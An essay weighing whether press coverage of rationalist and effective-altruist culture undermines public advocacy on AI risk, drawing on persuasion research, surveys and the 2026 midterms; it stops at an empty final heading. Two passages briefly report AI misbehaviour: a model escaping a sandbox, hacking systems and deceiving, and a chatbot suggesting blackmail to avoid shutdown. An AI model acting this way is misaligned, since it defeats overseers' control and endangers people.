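# Does the Culture of the Rationalist Community Hurt Public Advocacy on AI Risk?

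## The AI-risk community and what the press has reported about it

The rationalist community is a loose network of bloggers, programmers and researchers who want to reason better, mainly by using probability theory and psychological research on common errors of judgment. It grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, whose long blog series, the Sequences, appeared between 2006 and 2009, and around LessWrong, the forum he founded in 2009. Effective altruism (EA) is a related movement that shares many members with it. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can, using evidence and calculation to judge charities and careers, and their favoured causes include global health, farmed animals and threats to humanity's long-term survival. Some members of each group reject the other's label, and people at the edges of both often call themselves "adjacent".

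Rationalists were among the first people to warn about advanced AI. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at first studied how to design a "friendly" AI. By 2024 its staff had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction, and they turned towards policy and public communication. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A group that had long talked largely to itself was now trying to persuade the public, who may well have first read about its homes, donors and scandals. Whether that coverage makes people less willing to listen depends partly on what the press has reported.

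The field's early history helps explain why so many of its people know one another. Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley nonprofit behind LessWrong, says that in 2017 a newcomer could barely learn AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from public materials. Learning it took 200 hours or more, and most of the knowledge passed in conversation with a few researchers. By 2020, after Lightcone had opened a dedicated forum, 20 to 30 hours of reading was enough. In the earlier period, living near those researchers must have helped a great deal. People who made fortunes in technology paid for much of the work, and prominent donors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the people trained with this money went on to jobs in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the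 federal government.

Many rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area live in group houses, homes shared by several unrelated adults, partly to save on rent and partly for the company. Some also practise polyamory, having more than one romantic relationship at a time with everyone's knowledge. The community's best-known venue is Lighthaven, a former hotel in downtown Berkeley. Lightcone hosts conferences, researchers and residencies on its campus of about 30,000 square feet. Running Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million in 2025, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and clients paid about $3.2 million to rent the space.

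### Unusual homes and relationships

In 2023, Ellen Huet examined this way of life in Bloomberg Businessweek. She described a movement that "valorizes extremes" and argued that pursuing the most important goal above all else can bring clarity but can also give cover to despicable behaviour. In March 2024, The New Yorker published *Among the AI Doomsayers*, a feature on the AI-safety scene. One effective altruist who shared it was surprised to find it honest, balanced and even funny. A man mentioned in the article complained that it focused too much on the people and neglected their ideas.

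Nobody seriously disputes the basic facts. Rationalists write openly about group houses and polyamory, and neither is an offence. Huet makes the further, causal claim that these arrangements provide cover for bad behaviour. Only evidence about the behaviour can support that claim, and how many people share a house isn't evidence for or against it.

### Likeness to a religion

On 4 August 2025 the New York Times published "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion", by its technology reporter Cade Metz. According to SFist, a San Francisco news site, the article described rationalists reciting from the Sequences and holding an annual winter solstice gathering with group singing. It also quoted Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain, who said it would take "not much" more for the group to count as a cult.

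Metz had described the rationalists' concerns about AI as "near-religious", and eight days later a writer from the community challenged that wording in a recorded conversation. Metz replied that nobody knows how to get from present systems to one that could destroy humanity, so believing that it will happen takes a leap of faith, and a reporter should tell lay readers so. The interviewer said that an uncertain argument from evidence differs from faith, and cited the research group METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months. Metz answered that trend lines sometimes stop.

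Trends do sometimes stop. That is an objection to a forecast, and people make and dispute forecasts without any religion being involved. The solstice songs are a fair subject for a newspaper, but they have no bearing on whether the forecast is right.

The comparison to religion also extends well beyond Berkeley. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein finds deities, moral codes and threats of damnation across the technology world. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) presents a similar view from the philosopher Émile Torres, who sees AI "doomers" and the "accelerationists" who want to build faster as members of one futuristic faith. If resembling a religion discredits a belief about AI, it discredits the optimists' beliefs as well as the pessimists'.

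### The FTX money

The press has also covered the crimes of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major funder of EA. *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* (McBain, 2023) begins with a gifted mathematics student who wanted to do good. A moral philosopher advised the student to become a banker, reasoning that a rich person can give more away. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 after misusing its customers' funds. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and he received a 25-year sentence (Fortune, 2024).

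The fraud's connection to Lighthaven is less clear. FTX's trustees alleged that Bankman-Fried and other insiders used nearly $5 million of misappropriated money to help Lightcone buy the Rose Garden Inn, the hotel that became the campus. The Guardian broke the story in June 2024, and People of Color in Tech's *FTX Trustees Accuse Sam Bankman-Fried Of Funding A Group With Racist Ties* (2024) summarised it. Lightcone disputed the account, saying it had received about $4 million in grants and had spent nearly all of that before FTX collapsed, mostly on its earlier offices, LessWrong and the alignment forum. It also said it had offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets and that the estate had refused without a counter-offer. But Lightcone has conceded that without FTX there would have been nowhere near enough appetite for a risk like Lighthaven.

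The two sides eventually settled. The best available source for this is CinnasVerses, a pseudonymous critic on a forum hostile to the community, who quotes Lightcone as acknowledging that "Jaan", apparently Tallinn, helped fund the settlement. The settlement does not prove that Lightcone did anything wrong. The estate dated the transfers to between March and October 2022, and a bankrupt company's estate can often recover gifts made so soon before the bankruptcy, even when the recipient acted in good faith. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several EA projects, paid back an amount equal to everything it had received.

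Besides its claim about FTX, the Guardian criticized the choice of speakers at Lighthaven. It accused Manifest, a conference there on prediction markets (where people bet on future events), of giving a platform to racists and eugenicists. An attendee writing in Quillette (2024) called the report shabby and remembered a mathematics lecture, a debate on AI safety and a night market for rare items. The Guardian corrected at least one error. Some effective altruists agreed that the article was careless but thought its central point still held, and wanted nothing to do with people who promote such ideas, to whom several speakers and guests did have ties. The writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus had described the underlying habit in the New Yorker years earlier. He wrote that rationalists take pride in orderly debate on objectionable topics, often with objectionable people, because they think it is better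 to refute a vile idea than to make it forbidden knowledge. Even if they are wrong about that, Lightcone rents out its rooms and does not necessarily endorse every client's guest list.

### Misconduct and violence

Early in 2023, TIME published women's accounts of sexual harassment and abuse in EA circles. One of the women, an AI researcher, later told her story at length under the name Lucretia. She believes her career in alignment suffered needlessly because of a sexually abusive scene that overlapped with a branch of AI safety in Massachusetts and Silicon Valley. She wrote that she wanted to tell her story without media distortions, so at least one accuser was also unhappy with the coverage. Her allegations are serious because they concern the careers of people in the field as well as its image.

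The Zizians, a small splinter group around a blogger known as Ziz, have brought the community its worst headlines. Ziz moved in Bay Area rationalist circles before breaking with them. Byron (2025), in *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us*, wrote that members had allegedly killed at least four people and that a shootout with the Border Patrol in January 2025 had raised the death toll to six. That toll includes some of the group's own members. According to New Humanist, attackers allegedly stabbed Curtis Lind, the 80-year-old landlord of several members, more than 50 times in 2022. Lind survived and shot one of the attackers dead, but was murdered in January 2025, days before the shootout. The deaths are documented, but the courts have yet to decide who was responsible in most of the cases, which were still open at the time of the New Humanist article.

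SFist reports that Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, has admitted that the community had unwittingly made its gatherings a good breeding ground for such a group. Yudkowsky told the Times that early rationalists had made a point of tolerating weird people, and that some of those people turned out to be "genuinely crazy".

The fullest account from inside the community is *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, which the magazine Asterisk published in August 2025. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people with ties to such groups and counted perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, within a community that is otherwise "remarkably functional". One was Leverage Research, where occult beliefs spread so widely that even deciding whose turn it was to fetch the groceries meant working around colleagues' belief in demons and magic. Brennan attributes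 the problem partly to recruitment, because the Sequences seem to promise an art of thinking that will solve readers' problems and give them a part in saving the world, which appeals most to people whose lives are going badly.

The other part is the ideas themselves. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing a goal even when that breaks the usual rules. A person with both virtues and one bad premise can do terrible things. According to Brennan, the Zizians' premise was an obscure version of decision theory (the study of rational choice) under which one should always escalate when threatened. Fear of AI adds pressure, because someone who expects human extinction and cannot find a way to help may attach themselves to any project that offers one, or spend years trying to repair their own mind so they can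 be useful.

Shared housing matters less than the headlines suggest. Leverage's researchers lived together, dated one another and relied on their employer for meals, transport and help in a mental health crisis, and many lost touch with people outside the group. But Benton House, the first rationalist group house, was also intense and meant to recruit young talent for the cause, and its former residents remember learning to drive and getting a first programming job. Brennan thinks the difference was whether a group worked on something in the outside world or spent ten hours at a stretch on its members' feelings. That is plausible, though it rests on interviews, some of them with Brennan's exes and former clients. It also leaves open whether rationalists form more groups like Leverage than other people do. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are only "more interestingly dysfunctional",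 and nobody in the essay has the data to settle the question.

The most recent violence is harder to attribute, and by itself it is not evidence against the rationalist community. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. No one was hurt, and police soon arrested a suspect outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to kill everyone inside. Religion News Service opened its article on Torres's thesis with the attack, and readers could easily assume the attacker was a believer. But anger at AI companies had by then spread across both American parties, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the same month.

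### Lack of ordinary expertise

*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) makes its case through a parable about drones. In it, governments ignore the aviation engineers who worry about drones hitting passenger jets, and instead pay new graduates and eccentric bloggers to study the risk that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones at people. These researchers share houses and parties with the drone companies' staff, dismiss sceptics as ignorant, and stand ready to oversee a cartel that the companies have proposed for themselves. Greenwood says the United States is handling AI almost exactly like this, while the public worries about jobs, data centres and scams.

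There is some support for the claim about the public's priorities. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The point about regulators is also good, whatever one thinks of extinction, because people who have spent careers certifying aircraft know things about rules and inspections that one cannot learn from a forum. The parable about the dogs is less convincing. The dogs are funny because their threat is absurd, but people disagree about whether the threat from AI is absurd, so the parable will persuade only readers who have already decided that it is.

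*AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) is pure polemic. The October essay describes everyone else in the field as, in effect, a smokescreen for a core group around Yudkowsky. It opens with posts from 2023 in which Altman credits Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. These posts are evidence of Yudkowsky's influence, but nothing in them supports the essay's title. Polemics of this kind also cite one another. Greenwood's claim that safety researchers and company employees sometimes attend the same orgies links to Gyges's newsletter.

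The essay cites an OpenAI employee, posting as "roon", who wrote that Yudkowsky's circle are so deep in "their sex cult" and on their high horse that they have made themselves hard to take seriously. The same person then called Yudkowsky one of the century's most powerful philosophers and claimed to take his statements quite seriously after suppressing an "immune reaction". This is one insider's remark on social media, but evidently a person can ridicule someone and still respect them.

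### Three different charges

Oddness, wrongdoing and conflicts of interest are different charges, though critics often make them in a single sentence. Singing at the solstice is odd, and so to many readers is living with six friends and two partners, but neither harms anyone. Fraud, harassment and murder have victims, and courts and investigators can identify the culprits case by case. Reading the same forum as a culprit does not make a stranger guilty. A conflict of interest arises whenever people whose job is to check a company depend on its staff for money, housing or friendship, even if nobody involved is odd or has done wrong. Greenwood's picture of safety researchers in hot tubs with the employees they are supposed to oversee combines oddness with a conflict of interest. The conflict would be just as large if they met at a golf club, which nobody would find odd.

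## How a speaker's reputation could change what people believe

For bad press about the rationalist community to reduce support for AI risk advocacy, a person has to see a story about the community, connect it with an advocate they hear speaking about AI, trust that advocate less, and then doubt the warning or the policy that the advocate wants. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the story doesn't reduce that person's support.

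Most people never see any given story about the rationalist community. Many of those who do will later hear about AI from a senator or a computer scientist they have no reason to associate with Berkeley rationalists. Listeners who do make the connection may not mind that some rationalists live in group houses, since plenty of people have shared a house. Someone who stops trusting one advocate may still believe the warning about AI, because other people give it too or because of what they have seen AI do. They may also support an AI policy for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as worry about jobs.

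Only some people are affected at each step, so the fractions multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the public see the coverage, half of them connect it with the advocates they hear, and support for a policy falls by 10 percentage points among those who make the connection. They are 5% of the public, so total support falls by 0.5 points, which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Policy staff follow the field for a living, so the fractions could be much higher. If 90% of them see the coverage and 80% of those make the connection, the same 10-point fall lowers support among staff as a whole by 7.2 points.

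All these numbers are invented, and the last one, the 10-point fall, may well differ between the two groups. Policy staff often know advocates personally and can read their proposals. If that reduced the fall from 10 points to 2, the total loss among staff would be about 1.4 points. The example still shows how a national poll could find no damage while advocates were losing support among the people who draft bills.

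### What makes a speaker believable

Psychologists call an audience's judgment of a speaker "source credibility". *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the 1950s and divides it into competence, the speaker's ability to make valid statements on the subject, and trustworthiness, the speaker's willingness to make them. Fraud and conflicts of interest give listeners grounds to question an advocate's honesty, and a lack of ordinary expertise counts against the advocate's competence. Polyamory has no direct bearing on either, though some listeners will take it as a sign of poor judgment.

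In the classic experiment, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students short articles on four disputed topics and changed only the name at the end of otherwise identical copies. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students trusted, or the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% trusted. Among the 61 students who attended all three sessions, opinions moved towards the article in a net 23.0% of cases when the source was trusted and 6.6% when it was distrusted. The students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source.

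Distrust of an author hardly ever turned readers against his position. The steel shortage was the only topic on which more students moved away from the distrusted author's position than towards it, and the net difference was one student out of 26. This is sensible, because a speaker's unreliability is a reason to ignore his warning but not to believe the opposite.

The gap between the sources didn't last. Four weeks later, the net change in opinion was about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought the students had stopped connecting what they had read with who wrote it, which psychologists call the "sleeper effect". They didn't expect this to happen when a speaker and a position are so closely associated that people think of both together. Yudkowsky may be such a speaker, at least for people who know his name, and each new profile of him would renew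 the association.

Among students who read an article from a trusted source, 72% of those who already agreed with it thought the facts justified its conclusion, compared with 50% of those who did not. For distrusted sources, the figures were 51% and 37%. A student's existing opinion therefore mattered about as much as whether the source was trusted. Someone who dismisses AI-risk advocates as a cult may have lost faith in the argument because of the community's culture, or may have rejected the argument first and then used the culture to justify it.

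### Activists and climate researchers

Two lines of research come closer to the rationalists' situation. In 2013 Nadia Bashir, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, and four colleagues published five studies of how stereotypes of activists affect persuasion. In one study, undergraduates read one of three profiles of a feminist, then an article she had supposedly written. According to Priceonomics, the "typical" feminist organised rallies to press chief executives and politicians to resign, the "atypical" one held social events to raise money, and the third profile did not mention activism. Students who thought the typical feminist had written the article were less interested in acting on it.

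*Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (Jarrett, 2014) reports that the team found the same pattern when 140 Americans read about an environmentalist. Part of the reason was that readers did not want to associate with such a person. The typical environmentalist also motivated readers less than a neutral author whose profile did not mention activism, according to a passage quoted in *Ironic impact of activists* (Curry, 2013). So a bad image can make a speaker less effective than a stranger. Hovland and Weiss could not separate this harm from the benefit of a good reputation, because their study had no neutral author.

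It is unclear how much a bad reputation reduces a speaker's influence, since neither Jarrett nor Priceonomics gives the size of the effect, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. In the thesis *Perceptions of environmentalists and environmental activists*, Corral found generally positive stereotypes of both groups. Bashir told Priceonomics that the results would likely have been different in the 1960s, when more people admired hippies.

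The findings also apply only partly to rationalists. The typical activist in the experiment was both militant and eccentric, so the results don't isolate the effect of eccentricity. Participants also already had a stereotype of feminists or environmentalists, whereas most people have none of rationalists. Bashir's team did check whether participants simply disliked activists who seemed unlike themselves, and this did not explain the results. That is mildly good news for rationalists, who differ from most of their listeners.

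The other line of research concerns hypocrisy. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two online surveys in 2016 in which people read about a climate researcher who advised the public to use less energy. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) gives the sample as about 3,000 Americans, while Grist gives it as almost 5,000. On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher's credibility averaged 0.55 when he used little energy at home and 0.00 when he used a lot.

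The same researchers repeated the test with 3,646 Americans and added a question about policy (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019, *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*). Participants imagined a talk by a distinguished climate scientist who recommends one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. An audience member then asks about his energy use. In half the versions he has a modest home and a low energy bill, and in the other half he has a large home and a high bill. His credibility averaged 0.51 with the modest home and 0.07 with the large one, close to the earlier result.

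Support for his policy fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. As a share of each scale's range, credibility fell by 22% and policy support by 5%. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the fall in support was too small to distinguish from chance. The credibility figure is somewhat inflated because one of its six questions asked whether the researcher's behaviour matched his advice, and participants who answered no were only reporting what the story said.

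In a further survey of 1,772 people, a researcher regained most of his lost credibility if he had cut his flying or home energy use. Respondents seem to have judged him more on his present conduct than on his past conduct.

Living in a group house does not contradict a warning about AI. Someone who says AI may kill everyone while earning a salary from a company that builds it would be a closer parallel to the climate scientist with a large carbon footprint. The carbon-footprint results are a better guide to how audiences might treat that person than to how they might treat a polyamorous rationalist.

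None of these experiments tested the effect of news coverage of rationalist life. Researchers could easily design a direct test in which they give people a profile of an AI-risk advocate, mention an unconventional household in half of the copies, and ask everyone about the risk and about regulation. Without such a test, the 10-point fall in the worked example remains a guess. The climate result suggests that a large loss of trust can go with a small loss of support.

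### How many people know of the community

The best figures on public awareness are for effective altruism (EA). Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Twelve per cent said they had heard of EA, but people often claim to recognise terms they don't know, and the group estimated that only 1–2% really had.

Even fewer connected EA with FTX. In another Rethink Priorities survey, taken after FTX collapsed, 18 of the 233 respondents who had encountered EA mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA means or where they had first heard of it. They made up nearly 8% of those who knew of EA and 1.1% of the whole sample. These questions would not identify people who thought less of EA after the fraud but answered with a plain definition.

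If 2% of the public know of the community and half of them make the connection, the 10-point fall in the worked example lowers total support by 0.1 points. That estimate is probably too low, because a person can remember a headline about a cult in Berkeley without learning the words "effective altruism". Rethink Priorities also did not survey policy staff separately, so the example's high figures for them are untested.

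The survey is also getting old. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher who had quit Anthropic, caused widespread public alarm with a Twitter thread. The Wall Street Journal then reported on Coxon's formative years among London rationalists. As more people pay attention to AI risk, more of them also learn who has been warning about it.

### People who made the connection

Josh Marshall, who founded the American political news site Talking Points Memo, wrote in *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* that he had known loosely of the rationalist and longtermist communities but had felt no pressing need to learn more. (Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now.) After looking into them, he came to think that their ideas, at least in popular form, were a mix of the absurd and the nonsensical. He wrote that it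 gave him "a lot of pause" that so many people who fear AI belong to this world. But he did not conclude from this that AI is fine, and he remained uncertain about the danger.

Marshall came to trust the speakers less, but he deliberately avoided dismissing their claim for that reason. Other readers may be less careful. Marshall also objected to the community's ideas, so more discreet living arrangements would not have resolved his complaint.

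Academics have known the community for longer. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes two of them. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared colleagues' suspicion to how you might feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics had written the field off as "very fringe". Krueger had earlier written on LessWrong that unsupported claims on the forum, such as the claim that AIs will be "rational agents", had led some established researchers to think its users were very confident but knew little.

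He also asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual academic venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy. A professor who heard those answers could reasonably stop listening for reasons unrelated to the researchers' romantic relationships. Transformer notes that safety researchers often live with and date one another, but its concern is that people in a closed circle can mistake agreement for truth.

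Academics' suspicion has since eased a good deal. Saphra calls safety research a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. The researchers still lived together and dated one another, so their private lives evidently weren't a lasting barrier. AI's rapid progress more likely explains the change, because it made the subject harder to dismiss.

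### A friendly audience at Harvard

Soares, the president of MIRI, is about as closely tied to the community as a speaker can be. On 11 March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put objections to him for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's opinions before and after the event. Each time, attendees chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

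The researchers could match answers from both surveys for 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. Their median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from roughly 50% to 70%. The wide ranges make the shift look bigger than it was. The mean rose only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 attendees, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it, and 6 lowered it.

So a well-known member of the community can persuade people who are willing to attend an event. These people chose to spend an evening on a book about extinction, and most already rated the danger far higher than AI researchers do. People repelled by the press coverage probably stayed at home. There was no comparison group, the follow-up took place the same evening, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author.

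Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The experts may have known more about the community, but they had surely also heard the arguments before, and ten people are too few to show which explains the difference.

A written argument can also have an effect without a speaker. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson gave 100 people one of four short texts on AI risk, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned. Wilson had no control group either, and 20 of the readers were friends and family. Neither study varied what people knew about the messenger, so neither can show whether the coverage would have weakened the effect.

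### The 2026 midterms

The midterm elections gave well-funded opponents a reason to use the community's reputation against it. Transformer reported that by the spring primaries, the political committee Leading the Future had raised more than $50 million to support candidates it considered "pro-AI". Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of the main fundraising operation for AI safety.

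In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in November 2026, Transformer judged that pro-safety campaign groups had succeeded while the industry's had done poorly, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Transformer has a stake in the subject, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the EA-linked grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

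These results count against the idea that the community's reputation ruins every cause associated with it. They do not rule out a smaller harm, because Democrats won by such wide margins that a pro-safety candidate could have lost some votes over AI and still won easily. The results also cannot show whether attack ads mentioned candidates' ties to EA. Measuring the effect of such ads would require a record of the ads and a comparison between voters who saw them and similar voters who did not.

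## Would other messengers persuade more people?

If the rationalist community's reputation puts off some listeners, one remedy is for other people to give the warning. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* made that case in April 2026 ("normies" is slang for people outside a subculture). John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore who now campaigns on AI risk, said the movement should "build an army of surrogates who are regular people" and have them speak in their own communities. Alex McCoy, who builds support on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, pointed out that the industry will always have more money than its critics. Safety advocates therefore need powerful allies, most of whom worry about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. McCoy would start from those worries, adding, "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet" (the murderous AI in the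 Terminator films).

Both proposals change what people hear as well as who says it. A mother who talks about chatbots at a school meeting is a new messenger with a new message, and if she persuades the audience, either could be the reason. No one offered figures, either. Akshyae Singh, who trains online creators to cover AI, complained that people in the field rarely try anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it will work. Some evidence exists, but more of it concerns messages than messengers.

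### Scientists

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for research behind modern AI, have the expertise that critics say Berkeley's rationalists lack. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, and he left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But other eminent scientists disagree, including Yann LeCun, who shared the same Turing Award and rejects the fear of extinction. Listeners therefore can't settle the question by credentials alone.

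Hinton and Bengio both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction in May 2023. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the warning. Searches measure curiosity rather than belief, and in various polls about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Still, no popular movement followed the warning, even though it would be hard to find better signatories.

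*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, IZA, 2025) tested whether scientists persuade people more than journalists do on a different question about AI, its effect on the environment. The researchers divided 2,142 American adults into five groups. Four groups read a short text that described this effect as either positive or negative and came from either a scientist or a journalist reporting scientists' findings. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to +100.

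The positive text raised the average rating by 20.4 points when a scientist gave the message and by 20.7 when a journalist did. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points with the scientist and 30.4 with the journalist. The messenger made a detectable difference to only one outcome, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge, and the study measured so many outcomes that this could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier study of home heating, in which the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness made no difference.

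Most participants probably found both the scientist and the journalist respectable, so the experiment can't show what happens when a speaker has a bad reputation. Hovland and Weiss found that a source almost everyone trusted was initially much more persuasive than one almost nobody trusted. But replacing one respectable speaker with another may gain very little.

### Chief executives and a real incident

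The heads of AI companies know what they are building, and warning about their own products seems to go against their interests. Sceptics answer that these warnings can also be advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful.

The American research firm Engagious tested such warnings on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of tests in which participants listened to a script and turned a dial to show what they liked and disliked. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

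For the August round, the firm replaced the three executives with the story of a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. An OpenAI model had escaped from its "sandbox", a closed test environment, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable" but doesn't name a sponsor or say how many people took part, so readers can't tell how large the effect was.

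The test also can't show that executives are poor messengers. Suppose, with invented scores, that conservatives rated the July script 40 out of 100 and the August script 60. The incident might have added all 20 points, or conservatives might have disliked the executives so much that removing them added 20 points whatever took their place, or both changes might have contributed. The firm had also rewritten other passages, and the August script admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. To separate the causes, researchers would need to randomly assign people to four scripts, with and without the executives and with and without the incident. Brodeur and colleagues could isolate the messenger's effect because they varied the message and the messenger independently in this way.

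Participants in July supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Whatever the explanation, advocates who want a law passed may not need to convince anyone of the extinction risk.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages without varying who delivered them. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans, using 18 short messages on six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked that theme fourth. The method only ranks messages against one another, so the existential risk messages may still persuade people. The Seismic Foundation, which ran the test with partners, campaigns for the strategy that the results favour, but the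 method is standard and the result is believable. If a rationalist talks about extinction and a nurse talks about jobs, the nurse will probably do better, but this may have little to do with the reputation of either.

### Politicians, a prince and a friar

Politicians can bring their supporters to an issue. In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. According to Transformer, Sanders took up the issue before others in Washington because he has built his politics on opposing unaccountable billionaires. His supporters already have a reason to distrust AI companies, and they can hear the rationalists' argument from a politician they know.

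His opponents may reject it for the same reason. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, used to work on environmental policy and saw climate change become a partisan issue in the United States. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* he says that AI safety must avoid this "at all costs". Conservative messengers are one protection against it. In 2025 Congress considered a ban on state AI laws, and 99 senators voted to strike it down after Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Senator Marsha Blackburn had rallied opposition on the right. That is good evidence that unlikely allies can help win a vote, though a senator could vote to let states regulate AI without fearing extinction.

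In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety nonprofit, gathered an even less likely group of people, few of whom resembled Berkeley rationalists. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses humans until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

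A list like this reassures readers that the worry isn't confined to one subculture. It might also put some of them off, since many of Bannon's followers dislike Prince Harry, and many of Harry's admirers no doubt dislike Bannon. Signing a statement is also much less work than arguing for it on air every week, and nobody seems to have tested whether any signatory changed a follower's mind. The list is still connected to the community's donors, because one of them, Jaan Tallinn, co-founded the institute that organised it.

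### Paid creators

Online creators already have large audiences. ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. A single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. The Frame Fellowship, which Singh co-founded, trains experienced creators for eight weeks and requires them to devote 60% of their output in that time to AI's effects on society, which can include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

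These creators can reach people whom the field has mostly missed. Women are more than twice as concerned about AI as men, according to Seismic research that Transformer cites, but few women work in AI safety. Seven of the dozen or so Frame fellows were women. One was Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya and talks on TikTok about AI and work. Her audience is about 70% female.

The usual objection is about money. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has dismissed such efforts as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month, though Andreessen's side also spends heavily on persuasion. Viewers are entitled to know who paid for a video, and a creator who hides it deserves the criticism. But payment doesn't make a claim false, and it doesn't always buy agreement. The YouTube star Hank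 Green took ControlAI's money for an episode of his science show and still told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

Another weakness of creators is that they need clicks. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, because of a detail deep in the research paper. It then got 10 million views. The messenger was the same, so the one-word change apparently made the difference, although YouTube's recommendations may have helped. Advocates who worry about seeming alarmist may not want their message promoted with titles like this.

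### Jacob Coxon

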